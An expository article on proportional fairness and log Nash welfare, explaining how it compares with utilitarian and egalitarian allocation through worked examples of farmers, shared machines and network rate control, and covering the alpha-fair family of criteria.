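# Proportional fairness and log Nash welfare: what they favour, and how they compare with utilitarian and egalitarian allocation

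## Three ways to judge a division of resources

Proportional fairness is a standard for dividing a scarce resource, such as water, money or network capacity, among people. In most settings, it means choosing the allocation that maximises the product of everyone's utilities, where a utility is a number for how well off a person is. Economists call this product Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. The standard is also called log Nash welfare, because calculations usually replace the product with a sum of logarithms.

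The utilitarian criterion favours the allocation with the largest total utility, however it is distributed. The egalitarian criterion favours the allocation that gives the worst-off person the most utility. Maximising the product of utilities usually gives an allocation between these two, and most of the literature on it concerns where exactly that allocation falls and who benefits.

### People, allocations and utilities

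A division problem starts with a group of people and a set of feasible allocations, which are the possible ways to divide the resource. Each allocation gives each person some utility, so an allocation among n people produces a list of n numbers, such as (6, 3) for two people. The utility set contains all the lists that feasible allocations produce.

From this point the three criteria use only the utility set. Two allocations with the same list of utilities count as equally good, even if different processes produced them. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter on these criteria, Moulin calls this approach reductionist. It leaves out, for example, whether one person would prefer another's share, because that depends on the shares themselves and not just on how well off each person is with their own.

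Utility measures different things in different problems. In Moulin's examples it is the distance from a person's home to a public facility, or the quantity of vitamins a person's body extracts from a basket of fruit. Anyone can measure these and compare them between people. Tastes for a particular cake or for art have no such common scale, and part of the argument for using the product of utilities is how it handles that. Utilities here are zero or positive unless stated otherwise.

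An allocation is Pareto optimal if no feasible alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Pareto optimality is a nearly uncontroversial requirement. If such an alternative exists, nobody has reason to object to switching, so keeping the current allocation is wasteful. Checking for Pareto optimality also doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's.

Pareto optimality rules out little in many problems. If two people share a loaf of bread and each always wants more, every division that uses up the loaf is Pareto optimal. This includes giving it all to one person, since feeding the other would mean taking bread from the first. Moulin describes the property as orthogonal to distributive concerns, and points out that giving everything to a single person typically satisfies it. Choosing among Pareto optimal allocations takes a further criterion that can rank any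 two lists of utilities, and does so consistently, so that if the first list beats the second and the second beats the third, the first beats the third.

### The sum, the minimum and the product

The utilitarian criterion adds up the utilities and ranks allocations by the total.

The egalitarian criterion compares two divisions by their lowest utilities, and the division with the higher one is better. If the lowest utilities are equal, it compares the second lowest, then the third lowest, and so on until two differ. Economists call this rule leximin, short for lexicographic minimum, because it works the way a dictionary orders words. Network engineers call the resulting allocation max-min fair.

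Moulin illustrates the tie-breaking with a lifeboat problem. Five people are in the water, and the boat can take only certain groups of two or three people. A place in the boat is worth 10 to each person, and having to swim is worth 1. Rescuing two gives the ordered list (1, 1, 1, 10, 10), and rescuing three gives (1, 1, 10, 10, 10). The two lowest entries are the same in both lists, but the third is 1 when two are rescued and 10 when three are, so the egalitarian criterion favours rescuing three.

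Some authors drop the later steps of leximin. *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026), for example, defines egalitarian welfare as the minimum alone, listing it with the sum and the product. The minimum is easier to compute, but it treats (0, 100, 100) and (0, 0, 0) as equally good, so it can select an allocation that is not Pareto optimal, which leximin never does. However, no single formula can give each list a score that reproduces the leximin order, whereas the sum and the product are themselves scores.

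Nash welfare multiplies the utilities together. Ranking by the product and ranking by the sum of logarithms come to the same thing, for two reasons. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition:

log(u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ) = log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log uₙ

The logarithm of a product of utilities is the sum of their logarithms. Because the logarithm is strictly increasing, one allocation has a larger product than another exactly when it has a larger sum of log utilities. The two scores therefore always rank allocations the same way, and the base of the logarithm makes no difference.

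Taking the logarithm of the product preserves the ranking of allocations but changes the size of the gaps between them. Neither the gap between two products nor the gap between their logarithms is a natural measure of how much better one allocation is. The equivalence also requires every utility to be above zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero, and zero has no logarithm.

The logarithmic form is often more convenient because each person contributes a separate term. It also makes the treatment of inequality easy to see, since raising a person's utility from 1 to 2 adds as much to their term as raising it from 50 to 100.

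### One example, three answers

Suppose two farmers, one upstream and one downstream, draw water from the same stream, and only three irrigation schedules are feasible. Each farmer's utility is the tonnes of grain they harvest, with the upstream farmer's harvest listed first.

| Schedule | Harvests | Sum | Lowest | Product | Sum of natural logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | 11 | 1 | 10 | 2.30 |
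| B | (6, 3) | 9 | 3 | 18 | 2.89 |
| C | (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 16 | 2.77 |

All three schedules are Pareto optimal, since switching from one to another always leaves one of the farmers with less grain. A is best by the utilitarian criterion, C by the egalitarian criterion, and B by Nash welfare.

The moves between schedules explain the disagreement better than the totals do. Going from C to B, the upstream farmer gains 2 tonnes and the downstream farmer loses 1. Going from B to A, the upstream farmer gains 4 and the downstream farmer loses 2. A utilitarian approves both moves because the gain is twice the loss each time. An egalitarian rejects both because each lowers the smallest harvest, first from 4 tonnes to 3 and then from 3 to 1. Nash welfare rises with the first move and falls with the second. In the first, the upstream harvest grows by half and the downstream harvest shrinks by a quarter,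 so the product is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.75, or 1.125. In the second, the downstream farmer loses two thirds of a 3-tonne harvest, and the product falls from 18 to 10. Nash welfare depends on the size of each change relative to what the person already has, as does the percentage test that defines proportional fairness.

The result would be the same if the farmers could alternate between A and C from season to season. Their average harvests could then fall anywhere on the straight line from (10, 1) to (4, 4), and (6, 3) has the largest product of any point on that line.

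Which division Nash welfare favours depends on the numbers. If the downstream harvest under A were 2 tonnes instead of 1, the product would be 20, and Nash welfare and the utilitarian criterion would both favour A. In other problems, Nash welfare agrees with the egalitarian criterion. When two people divide a sum of money and each values money at its face amount, every division has the same total, so a utilitarian has no preference among them, but the product and the minimum are both largest at an equal split.

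Moulin calls the product "a sensible compromise" between the other two criteria. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) object to that kind of language. They argue that talk of trading fairness off against efficiency assumes that one person's utility can be weighed against another's, and they favour the product for cases where it cannot. Their objection is a good one for musical taste or the urgency of somebody's journey, where the sum of utilities has no clear meaning, but "compromise" seems harmless for tonnes of grain.

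Even with a clear common unit, people's intuitions depend on what is at stake. Moulin considers where to put a facility on a straight road when each resident wants it close by. Total distance is smallest at the median resident's home, while the longest trip is shortest halfway between the two outermost residents. Moulin finds the median location more appealing for a swimming pool, since people who live far out chose to do so, and the midpoint more appealing for a post office or police station, which meets a basic need. Maximizing the product of utilities doesn't determine a location until someone decides what distance counts as zero utility.

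### Where the product came from

The product of utilities was first used in economics to predict the outcome of bargaining. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can cooperate in more than one mutually beneficial way, and asked how much each should expect to gain. He measured each person's utility by their preferences between gambles, a method John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed a few years earlier, and set both utilities to zero if the two did not cooperate. He proved from a short list of conditions on a reasonable agreement that the solution must maximize the product of the two utilities.

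In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter small possessions without money. Nash's solution is for Bill to trade a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. On the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. A utilitarian would have Bill keep the ball, because it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. Bill would then gain 14 and Jack 4, which raises the sum from 17 to 18 but lowers the product to 56. When the two can also pay each other in money, and value it at face amount, Nash's solution gives them equal profits.

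Nash described what two rational people would agree to, and although his paper uses the phrase "fair bargains", it does not offer a rule for a whole society. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) proposed one in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*. They assumed that one alternative, the origin, is among the worst states for everybody, and measured each person's position from there. Nash had measured from the result of failing to agree. Nakamura and Kaneko set out several criteria of rationality for a social ranking and proved that only the Nash social welfare function meets them all.

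Economists and computer scientists still use this later version. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) applies it to people who form groups and care who else is in their own group. The paper measures utility from the state in which everyone is alone.

Engineers working on telephone and data networks arrived at the same product. In *Fairness in Network Optimal Flow Control*, Mazumdar, Mason and Douligeris (1991) used Nash's solution from game theory to propose that a network serving several classes of user should maximise the product of their individual performance measures.

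The name "proportional fairness" came a few years later from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Kelly. His 1997 article covered charging and rate control for elastic traffic, which can speed up or slow down to suit the capacity available. *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) then studied how a large network could reach a fair allocation without computing it centrally.

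Kelly and his co-authors started from a simple scheme of the kind the internet uses. Each computer raises its sending rate by small fixed steps while the network is clear, and cuts the rate by a fraction when it detects congestion. They generalised the scheme and proved that the rates settle at a proportionally fair allocation. To do this, they found a quantity that the network implicitly maximises and showed that the adjustments keep increasing it. The result gave engineers a procedure by which thousands of machines could reach an agreement that satisfies Nash's condition.

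### Two confusions of name

Nash welfare is different from Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice, but the outcome need not be good for the players. Suppose two people each decide whether to contribute to a joint project. If both contribute, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, the contributor gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each person does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is (1, 1), where Nash welfare, the product of the two payoffs, is 1. Nash welfare is highest at (3, 3), where it is 9. The two ideas can coincide by design. Elokda and colleagues study schemes in which people bid repeatedly for a scarce resource with tokens they cannot sell, and show that in many such settings the equilibrium maximises long-run Nash welfare.

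The other mix-up is over the word "proportional". In the theory of fair division, an allocation among n people is proportional if each person receives at least 1/n of the total value by their own valuation. In proportional fairness, the word refers to gains and losses as percentages of what people have. The allocation with the largest product of values is also proportional in the first sense when goods can be split freely and people's values for them add up, but it may not be when items can't be split.

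Suppose Ann and Ben each divide 100 points among a clock, a lamp and a desk to show how much they value them. Ann gives the clock 49, the lamp 2 and the desk 49, while Ben gives them 10, 40 and 50. The product of their values is largest when Ann gets the clock and Ben gets the rest, which is worth 49 to Ann and 90 to Ben. This allocation is not proportional, because Ann is one point short of half her total. Moving the lamp to Ann would make it proportional, with 51 for Ann and 50 for Ben, but would lower the product from 4,410 to 2,550.

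## The proportional fairness test

An allocation is proportionally fair if no feasible change to it brings percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. Write x₁, …, xₙ for the utilities of n people under the allocation, all of them above zero, and y₁, …, yₙ for their utilities under some other feasible allocation. Then x passes the test if every y in the utility set satisfies

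(y₁ − x₁)/x₁ + (y₂ − x₂)/x₂ + … + (yₙ − xₙ)/xₙ ≤ 0

Each term is one person's gain or loss as a fraction of what they have under x. Since (yᵢ − xᵢ)/xᵢ equals yᵢ/xᵢ − 1, adding n to both sides gives an equivalent condition that is easier to calculate with:

y₁/x₁ + y₂/x₂ + … + yₙ/xₙ ≤ n

*Harm Ratio* (Ebadian, Freeman and Shah, 2024) also divides the sum of the ratios by n, so the average ratio may not exceed 1. It counts any allocation that leaves someone with zero utility as a failure, because a percentage change from zero is undefined.

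With two people, a change that helps one and hurts the other is worth making when the gainer's percentage gain exceeds the loser's percentage loss. With more people, the percentages are added together, so small losses to many can outweigh a large gain to one. A change that gives one person 40% more and ten others 5% less is not worth making, because the losses add up to 50%.

The farmers' schedule B, with harvests of 6 and 3 tonnes, passes the test. Switching to A, with harvests of 10 and 1, raises the upstream harvest by two thirds and cuts the downstream harvest by the same proportion. Switching to C, with 4 tonnes each, cuts the upstream harvest by a third and raises the downstream harvest by a third. In both cases, the proportional changes sum to zero. A fails because switching to B cuts the upstream harvest by 40% but triples the downstream harvest. C fails because switching to B raises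 the upstream harvest by 50% and cuts the downstream harvest by only 25%.

The percentages are measured relative to the allocation being tested, so they depend on the direction of the move. Moving from B to C gives a gain and a loss of 33% each, while moving back gives a gain of 50% and a loss of 25%. For some pairs of allocations, the total percentage gain exceeds the total percentage loss in both directions, so neither allocation passes.

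### Why the test and the product agree

The test follows from the slope of the logarithm, which is 1/u at utility u, so a small gain d raises log u by about d/u, the gain as a fraction of u. Adding up people's fractional gains and losses therefore gives the rate at which the sum of logs changes.

To turn this into a proof, suppose that the utility set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Let x be the point with the largest sum of logs, and y any other feasible point. Convexity means that it is possible to go only a fraction t of the way from x to y, which gives each person xᵢ + t(yᵢ − xᵢ). As t rises from zero, the sum of logs initially changes at the rate

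(y₁ − x₁)/x₁ + … + (yₙ − xₙ)/xₙ

If this rate were positive, a small enough step from x towards y would raise the sum of logs, which is impossible because x maximises that sum. So the rate is zero or negative for every y, and x passes the test.

The converse uses the concavity of the logarithm, whose curve never rises above its tangent lines. The tangent at xᵢ gives

log yᵢ ≤ log xᵢ + (yᵢ − xᵢ)/xᵢ

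Adding this up over everyone shows that the sum of logs at y is at most the sum of logs at x plus the total of the percentage changes. If x passes the test, that total is zero or less, so no feasible y has a larger sum of logs than x.

Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015), in *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource*, prove that a proportionally fair allocation x maximises the product of utilities over any set of options, even if the utility set is not convex. Proportional fairness means that for every alternative y, the ratios yᵢ/xᵢ average at most 1. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so the geometric mean of these ratios is also at most 1, and the product of utilities at y cannot exceed the product at x.

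At most one list of utilities can pass the test. Suppose x and y both pass, and let rᵢ be the ratio yᵢ/xᵢ. Since x passes, the ratios rᵢ add up to at most n. Since y passes, the reciprocals 1/rᵢ also add up to at most n, so the two sums together are at most 2n. But a positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, and equals 2 only when the number is 1. The two sums together are therefore also at least 2n, so every ratio must be 1, and x and y are the same list.

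On a convex set, the test and the product therefore select the same list, and *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) uses them interchangeably. Ebadian and colleagues show that a somewhat weaker condition is enough, namely that for any mixture of two feasible lists, some feasible list gives everyone at least as much as the mixture would. They also require the utility set to be compact (closed and bounded), which ensures that a largest product exists.

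### A worked example

Suppose Cara and Dev share six hours on a workshop machine. Cara makes one item an hour and Dev needs two hours for each item. If utility is the number of items a person makes, the feasible utilities are all the nonnegative pairs with

u₁ + 2u₂ ≤ 6

where u₁ is Cara's utility and u₂ is Dev's. The sum of utilities is largest at (6, 0), where Cara has the machine all day. The minimum is largest at (2, 2), which takes two hours for Cara and four for Dev. For the product, no time should go to waste, so u₁ = 6 − 2u₂ and the product is (6 − 2u₂)u₂. This is largest at u₂ = 1.5, which gives (3, 1.5), or three hours each.

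Every move along the frontier from (3, 1.5) brings a gain and a loss of the same percentage:

| New utilities | Change for Cara | Change for Dev | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | +100% | −100% | 0 |
| (4, 1) | +33% | −33% | 0 |
| (2, 2) | −33% | +33% | 0 |
| (0, 3) | −100% | +100% | 0 |

Each person has three hours, so moving an hour from one to the other cuts one person's output by a third and raises the other's by a third, and the two changes add up to zero. Allocations inside the frontier leave the machine idle for part of the day, so the percentage changes from moving to one of them add up to less than zero.

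At (2, 2), moving an hour from Dev to Cara raises her output by 50% and lowers Dev's by 25%, so (2, 2) fails the test. At (6, 0), Dev's percentage change is undefined because Dev's output is zero. At the nearby allocation (5.8, 0.1), a move to (3, 1.5) would lower Cara's output by 48% and raise Dev's by 1,400%, so that allocation fails too.

Cao and colleagues give the general solution for a limit of this form. If the only constraint is c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ ≤ 1, the proportionally fair utility for person i is 1/(ncᵢ). Dividing the limit here by 6 gives c₁ = 1/6 and c₂ = 1/3, so the utilities are again 3 and 1.5. Each cᵢ is the share of the machine's time that one unit of utility takes, so the formula gives everyone an equal share of the time, from which each person gets as much utility as they can.

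The test requires every feasible y to satisfy y₁/x₁ + … + yₙ/xₙ ≤ n. The boundary set by this inequality is flat and passes through x. In the workshop, the inequality is u₁/3 + u₂/1.5 ≤ 2, which is the original limit divided by 3. When the frontier is curved, the flat boundary touches the utility set at x, and the rest of the set lies beneath it.

A proportionally fair allocation x therefore also maximises a weighted total, in which each person's utility is divided by what they have at x. One of Cara's items adds a third to this total, and one of Dev's adds two thirds. The weights adjust if somebody measures their own utility on a different scale, since yᵢ/xᵢ stays the same when both numbers double. However, nobody can work out the weights in advance, because they depend on the allocation they are supposed to identify.

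### The 1/n guarantee

The ratio form of the test guarantees everyone a minimum utility. The ratios yᵢ/xᵢ are non-negative and add up to at most n, so none can exceed n. If y is the allocation that is best for person i, then xᵢ is at least 1/n of person i's maximum utility. With ten people, for example, each gets at least a tenth of their maximum.

In the workshop, Cara could make at most 6 items and Dev at most 3. The proportionally fair allocation gives them 3 and 1.5, exactly half of their maximums. They get no more than this floor because the frontier is a straight line between the points where one person gets their maximum and the other gets nothing. If the frontier bulges outwards, both people end up above the floor. For example, if the limit were u₁² + u₂² ≤ 1, each could get at most 1, and the proportionally fair allocation would give each about 0.71.

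When goods can be split freely, a proportionally fair allocation gives each of n people at least 1/n of the value of all the goods, by their own valuation. *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (2022), a paper on dividing items that arrive one at a time, proves this by contradiction. If everybody gives up 1% of everything they hold, the percentage losses add up to n%, and the resulting pile is 1% of all the goods. Giving the pile to someone who has less than 1/n of the total value, by their own valuation, raises that person's utility by more than n%. The gains then exceed the losses, so the original allocation was not proportionally fair.

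The floor also limits the loss of total utility under the criterion. If nobody could do more than n times better, the total could not be more than n times larger. The actual loss is usually much smaller than this bound allows.

Some people can receive exactly the guaranteed minimum while others receive more. *Structural Properties of Proportional Fairness* (Massoulié, 2007) describes a network with two links, each able to carry one unit of data per second. Users 1 and 2 each need one of the links, and user 3 needs both. If utility is the rate at which a user receives data, the sum of log utilities is largest when users 1 and 2 each receive 2/3 and user 3 receives 1/3. Any of them could have received 1 with the network to themselves, so each of the three is guaranteed 1/3. User 3 gets exactly that, and the others get twice as much. Cutting user 3 off entirely would raise the other two by 50%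 each, and these gains add up to 100%, the same as user 3's loss.

### When no option passes

The proof that a product-maximising allocation passes the test relied on taking a small step towards the alternative, so it does not apply when only whole steps are possible. Suppose Cara and Dev have only two workshop layouts to choose from, with utilities (4, 1) and (1, 3). The first has the higher Nash welfare, with a product of 4 against 3. But switching from (4, 1) to (1, 3) lowers Cara's utility by 75% and raises Dev's by 200%, so (4, 1) fails the test. Switching back raises Cara's utility by 300% and lowers Dev's by 67%, so (1, 3) fails as well.

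In this situation, the percentages favour moving in both directions, because whoever is badly off has a small base and a large gain is a huge percentage of it. The logarithm dampens large gains, since each further unit adds less than the last, but the test counts every unit at the starting rate. The two measures therefore agree over small steps, but the test is more demanding over large ones.

Choices of this kind come up in ordinary budgeting. In one example from Nicosia and colleagues, two people draw on a budget of 1 to fund whole projects, and each person's utility is the money spent on their own projects. If the smallest projects cost 0.01, the only Pareto optimal options are (1, 0) and (0.01, 0.02). The product of utilities is higher at (0.01, 0.02), which leaves 97% of the budget unspent. This option fails the test badly, because switching to (1, 0) would give the first person a 9,900%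 gain and the second a 100% loss. The option (1, 0) also fails, because one person has zero utility.

An option can pass the test even when the options are indivisible. The farmers had only three schedules, and B passed. In a different budget from the same paper, where one person has two projects costing 0.5 each and the other has two tiny ones, the Pareto optimal options are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.02). The second passes because switching to (1, 0) would double the first person's utility and reduce the other's to zero.

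Nicosia and colleagues show that if swapping people's utilities always gives another feasible list, only an equal allocation can pass the test. For example, (4, 1) fails because swapping to (1, 4) gives ratios of 1/4 and 4, which add up to more than 2. The same happens with any other unequal pair. An equal allocation that passes also has the largest total utility of any option.

Without convexity, the allocation with the largest product can also lose the 1/n guarantee, which depends on passing the test. When Ann and Ben divided the clock, lamp and desk, that allocation gave Ann 49 of her 100 points, just below the half that passing the test would have guaranteed her. Only the allocation with the largest product could have passed, so no division of those three goods as whole items is proportionally fair.

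Lotteries restore a solution. If Cara and Dev choose the layout (4, 1) with probability p and (1, 3) otherwise, their expected utilities are 1 + 3p and 3 − 2p. The product, 3 + 7p − 6p², is largest at p = 7/12, where Cara expects 2.75 and Dev expects about 1.83. Compared with this lottery, choosing (4, 1) for certain would give Cara 45% more and Dev 45% less. Choosing (1, 3) for certain would give Cara 64% less and Dev 64% more. The percentage changes sum to zero in both cases, so the lottery passes. Each of them also expects more than half of their best outcome, which is 4 for Cara and 3 for Dev.

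Randomising works because it adds every point on the straight line between the two options, which makes the set of expected utilities convex. This relies on expected utility being the right measure of how a person fares in a gamble, even though one person will still end up with a utility of 1 after the draw.

### Weights and payments

Some people may have a claim to count for more than others. The weighted version of the test multiplies each person's percentage change by a positive weight wᵢ:

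w₁(y₁ − x₁)/x₁ + … + wₙ(yₙ − xₙ)/xₙ ≤ 0

By the same proof, on a convex set this picks out the allocation with the largest value of w₁ log x₁ + … + wₙ log xₙ. A person with weight 2 counts as much as two people with weight 1 whose utilities always rise and fall together. Each person is now guaranteed a fraction of the most they could get that is at least their share of the total weight, wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ).

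In Frank Kelly's work on data networks, the weights are payments. Princeton University's *Lecture 15*, from a course on networks, therefore calls an allocation that passes the weighted test proportionally fair "per unit charge". On a single link, the rule divides the capacity in proportion to what each user pays. If the link carries 5 units and two users pay 4 and 1, they receive 4 units and 1 unit, and each pays 1 per unit.

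Kelly's 1997 article used this rule to solve a problem of information. Suppose that the operator of a network wants to maximise the sum of users' utilities, where each user has a concave utility function of the rate they receive, so that extra capacity is worth less to them the more they have. Only the users know these functions, so the operator can't calculate the answer. Kelly split the task into a problem for each user and a problem for the network:

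- Each user sees a price per unit of capacity and decides how much to pay. At price p, a payment of w buys a rate of w/p, and the user picks the payment that makes the utility of that rate, minus the payment, as large as possible.
- The network takes the payments as weights and finds the rates with the largest weighted sum of logs. It needs to know the payments and its own capacity, but nothing about anyone's utility.

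When the payments and the prices are consistent with each other, the rates also maximise the sum of utilities. A user keeps paying for more capacity until one more unit is worth exactly its price. On a single link everyone faces the same price, so an extra unit is worth the same to every user, and moving capacity between them can't raise total utility.

Suppose the two users of the 5-unit link have utilities of 4√x and 2√x at rate x. At a price of 1 per unit, the first user does best by paying 4 and the second by paying 1. The network divides the link in proportion to these payments, so the users get 4 units and 1 unit, and the resulting price is 1, the same price they responded to. Total utility is 8 + 2 = 10, compared with about 9.5 from an equal split. The example assumes that users take the price as given. A user big enough to move the price would have a reason to pay less.

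On a larger network, each link has its own price, and users pay the sum of the prices along their route. In Massoulié's network with two links, if each user pays 1, the price of each link settles at 1.5. Users 1 and 2 pay 1.5 per unit and receive 2/3, while user 3 pays 3 per unit and receives 1/3. If user 3 doubles their payment to 2, the price of each link rises to 2 and all three users receive 1/2. User 3's rate rises by only half because the extra demand makes both links more expensive.

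These are shadow prices, which measure how much the weighted sum of logs would rise if a link had slightly more capacity. A link with spare capacity has a price of zero. Kelly and colleagues studied both the rate control scheme that responds to congestion and a second kind, in which the network calculates explicit rates from the shadow prices. The Princeton lecture lists TCP Vegas, a version of the internet's congestion control, as an existing method whose sending rates implicitly maximise logarithmic utilities.

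Kelly's scheme maximises the total amount users are willing to pay, because they weigh their utility against money. A rich user with a trivial download can therefore outbid a poor one with an urgent message. The logarithm appears in the network's part of the problem, but the final allocation is the utilitarian one. Massoulié contrasts this with the case for the unweighted rule, which relies on Nash's bargaining theory and assumes that each user's utility is a linear function of their rate. Equal weights remove the advantage of having more money, but the resulting allocation maximises total utility only if the users' own utilities are logarithmic with equal weights.

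## The alpha-fair family between the sum and the minimum

Adding up the logarithms of people's utilities gives more weight to gains for the worse off than to equal gains for the better off. Any other increasing function that flattens out as utility grows would also do this. The alpha-fair family is a set of such functions with one adjustable number, alpha, which determines how much extra weight the worse off receive. Each member of the family ranks allocations by the total

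u₁^(1−α)/(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)/(1−α)

where α (alpha) is zero or any positive number except 1. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the sum of logarithms takes its place.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, trace the family to the economist Anthony Atkinson, who studied it in 1970. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, brought it into network engineering through a generalised version of the percentage test. An allocation x is α-fair if every feasible y satisfies

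(y₁ − x₁)/x₁^α + … + (yₙ − xₙ)/xₙ^α ≤ 0

At α = 0 every denominator is 1, so an allocation passes the test only if no feasible change raises the total. At α = 1 the terms are percentage changes, as in proportional fairness. On a convex utility set, an allocation passes the test for a given α exactly when it has the highest score for that α. The proof is the same as for the logarithm, but with a different slope.

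### From the sum to the minimum

At α = 0 the score is simply the sum of utilities, so the family starts at the utilitarian criterion.

As α approaches 1, u^(1−α) approaches 1 while the denominator approaches 0, and the score grows without limit. Subtracting the constant 1/(1−α) from each person's term fixes this. It lowers the score of every allocation by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same, and it leaves

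(u^(1−α) − 1)/(1−α)

which approaches log u. For u = 2 it is 0.718 at α = 0.9 and 0.696 at α = 0.99, and log 2 is 0.693. The reason is that u^(1−α) is close to 1 + (1−α) log u when 1−α is small.

The egalitarian criterion appears at the other end, as α grows without limit. For α above 1 all the scores are negative, and the best allocation is the one with the smallest sum of 1/u^q, where q = α − 1. Take two lists of n utilities, each in increasing order, and suppose that they first differ at position k, where the first list has a and the second has a smaller number b. Leximin favours the first list. The entries before position k contribute the same to both sums and cancel out. The first list has n − k + 1 entries left, all at least a, so they contribute at most (n − k + 1)/a^q. The second list's remaining entries contribute at least 1/b^q. The first list therefore has the smaller sum whenever

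(a/b)^q > n − k + 1

Since a/b is greater than 1, this holds for every large enough q.

In the farmers' example, schedule A gave harvests of (10, 1), B gave (6, 3) and C gave (4, 4). A has the highest score for α below about 0.48, B for α between 0.48 and 2, and C for larger α. B and C tie at exactly α = 2, because 1/6 + 1/3 equals 1/4 + 1/4. Nash welfare selects B, but so do many other criteria in the family.

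No single value of α reproduces the leximin ranking of every pair of lists, because a/b can be arbitrarily close to 1. But when people share resources such as network links, the selected allocation still converges to the egalitarian one as α grows. Mo and Walrand prove this by contradiction. If the α-fair allocations converged to something else, some user could receive more at the expense only of users who have more than that user. If G of those users each gave up a small amount d so that this user could gain d, the loss in score would be at most about G × (u/v)^α times the gain, where u is the user's own rate and v is the lowest rate among the G users. Since u is less than v, this factor shrinks to zero as α grows, so for large enough α the transfer would raise the score. This contradicts the assumption that the allocation already had the highest score.

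In *A Fast Distributed Stateless Algorithm for α-Fair Packing Problems*, Marašević, Stein and Zussman (2015) showed how large an α is enough to bring the alpha-fair allocation close to the egalitarian one. Their result applies when each unit of a person's utility uses a fixed amount of each limited resource, with units chosen so that every limit is 1 and every nonzero amount is at least 1. If n people have equal weights and the largest amount is A, then everyone's utility is within a fraction ε of its egalitarian level once α is at least ln(nA)/ε. For 100 users of a data network in which every link has the same capacity, A is 1, and an α of about 46 brings every rate within 10% of the egalitarian rate. The bound grows with the logarithm of n, so an α of about 138 is enough for a million users.

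### Four requirements that lead to the family

Moulin derives the same functions from requirements on how to rank distributions of positive utilities. He assumes that raising one person's utility, with the others unchanged, is always an improvement, and that only the utilities matter, not who has them. He then adds four conditions that are more demanding.

One is continuity, which means that a small enough change in utilities cannot reverse a strict ranking. Leximin violates it because it ranks (1, 100) above (1, 1), but raising both utilities in (1, 1) by any amount, however small, reverses the ranking. For example, leximin ranks (1.001, 1.001) above (1, 100). Leximin is therefore a limit of the family and not a member.

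Another condition is that the ranking ignores people whose utility does not change. For example, the harvest of a farmer on a different stream should not affect the choice between two irrigation schedules. Moulin argues that otherwise nobody could settle a small division problem without first deciding which bystanders to include.

Some reasonable-looking criteria fail this condition. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) discusses one that multiplies total utility by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. If the third farmer harvests nothing under either schedule, schedule B scores higher than schedule A, 5 to 4.33. If the third farmer harvests 20 tonnes under either schedule, A scores higher, 18.33 to 17.67.

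With three or more people, these two conditions together imply that the ranking follows the total g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ) for some increasing function g.

The next condition is that a common change of units, such as measuring all harvests in kilograms instead of tonnes, should not change the ranking. Adding 1 to every utility before multiplying, in order to avoid zeros, breaks this rule. In tonnes, (4, 1) then scores 5 × 2 = 10 and beats (2.1, 2.1), which scores 9.61, but in kilograms (2,100, 2,100) beats (4,000, 1,000). The only functions g that satisfy the condition, apart from constant factors, are u^p for positive p, log u, and −1/u^q for positive q.

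This condition is stronger than it looks, because a change from tonnes to units of 100 kilograms gives the same numbers as a real tenfold rise in every harvest. The ranking must therefore treat a choice between two poor farmers the same way as a choice between two farmers who are both ten times richer. Someone who thinks inequality matters mainly when people are below some minimum would reject the condition.

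Under the last condition, the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse if the total stays the same and the gap between them narrows. This excludes u^p with p above 1. With p = 2, (9, 1) scores 82 and (5, 5) scores 50. The remaining functions are the alpha-fair family, with p = 1 − α when α < 1 and q = α − 1 when α > 1, and the conditions do not determine α.

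### Alpha as an exchange rate

A small gain d raises the score of a person with utility u by d/u^α. Compare a person at utility uᵢ with a better-off person at uⱼ. A unit for the first is worth

(uⱼ/uᵢ)^α

units taken from the second. The table gives the rate when one person has four times as much as the other, first in units of utility and then in percentages of what each has.

| α | Loss to the better-off person that balances a gain of 1 unit for the worse-off person | Loss to the better-off person that balances a gain of 1% for the worse-off person |
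|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 unit | 0.25% |
| 1/2 | 2 units | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4 units | 1% |
| 2 | 16 units | 4% |

At α = 1, a small transfer from the better-off person to the worse-off person is worthwhile even if almost three quarters of it is lost. As the percentage column shows, this is the only value at which a 1% gain counts the same for everyone. Below 1, the gain counts for more when it goes to the better-off person, and above 1, when it goes to the worse-off person.

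These rates apply to small changes, because the gap narrows as the transfer proceeds. At α = 1, raising someone from 1 to 2 justifies taking at most two units from a person who starts at 4, since (4, 1) and (2, 2) have the same product. At α = 2, it justifies taking about 2.7 units, far fewer than the 16 in the table.

### Atkinson's index, power means and priority for the worse off

Atkinson used these functions to measure inequality. He asked what equal level of utility would be exactly as good as the actual, unequal distribution. For a given α, this level is

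((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α))/n)^(1/(1−α))

For a fixed number of people, the power mean of their utilities with exponent 1 − α ranks allocations exactly as the α-fair score does. It is the ordinary average at α = 0, the geometric mean in the limit at α = 1 and the harmonic mean at α = 2, and it approaches the minimum as α grows.

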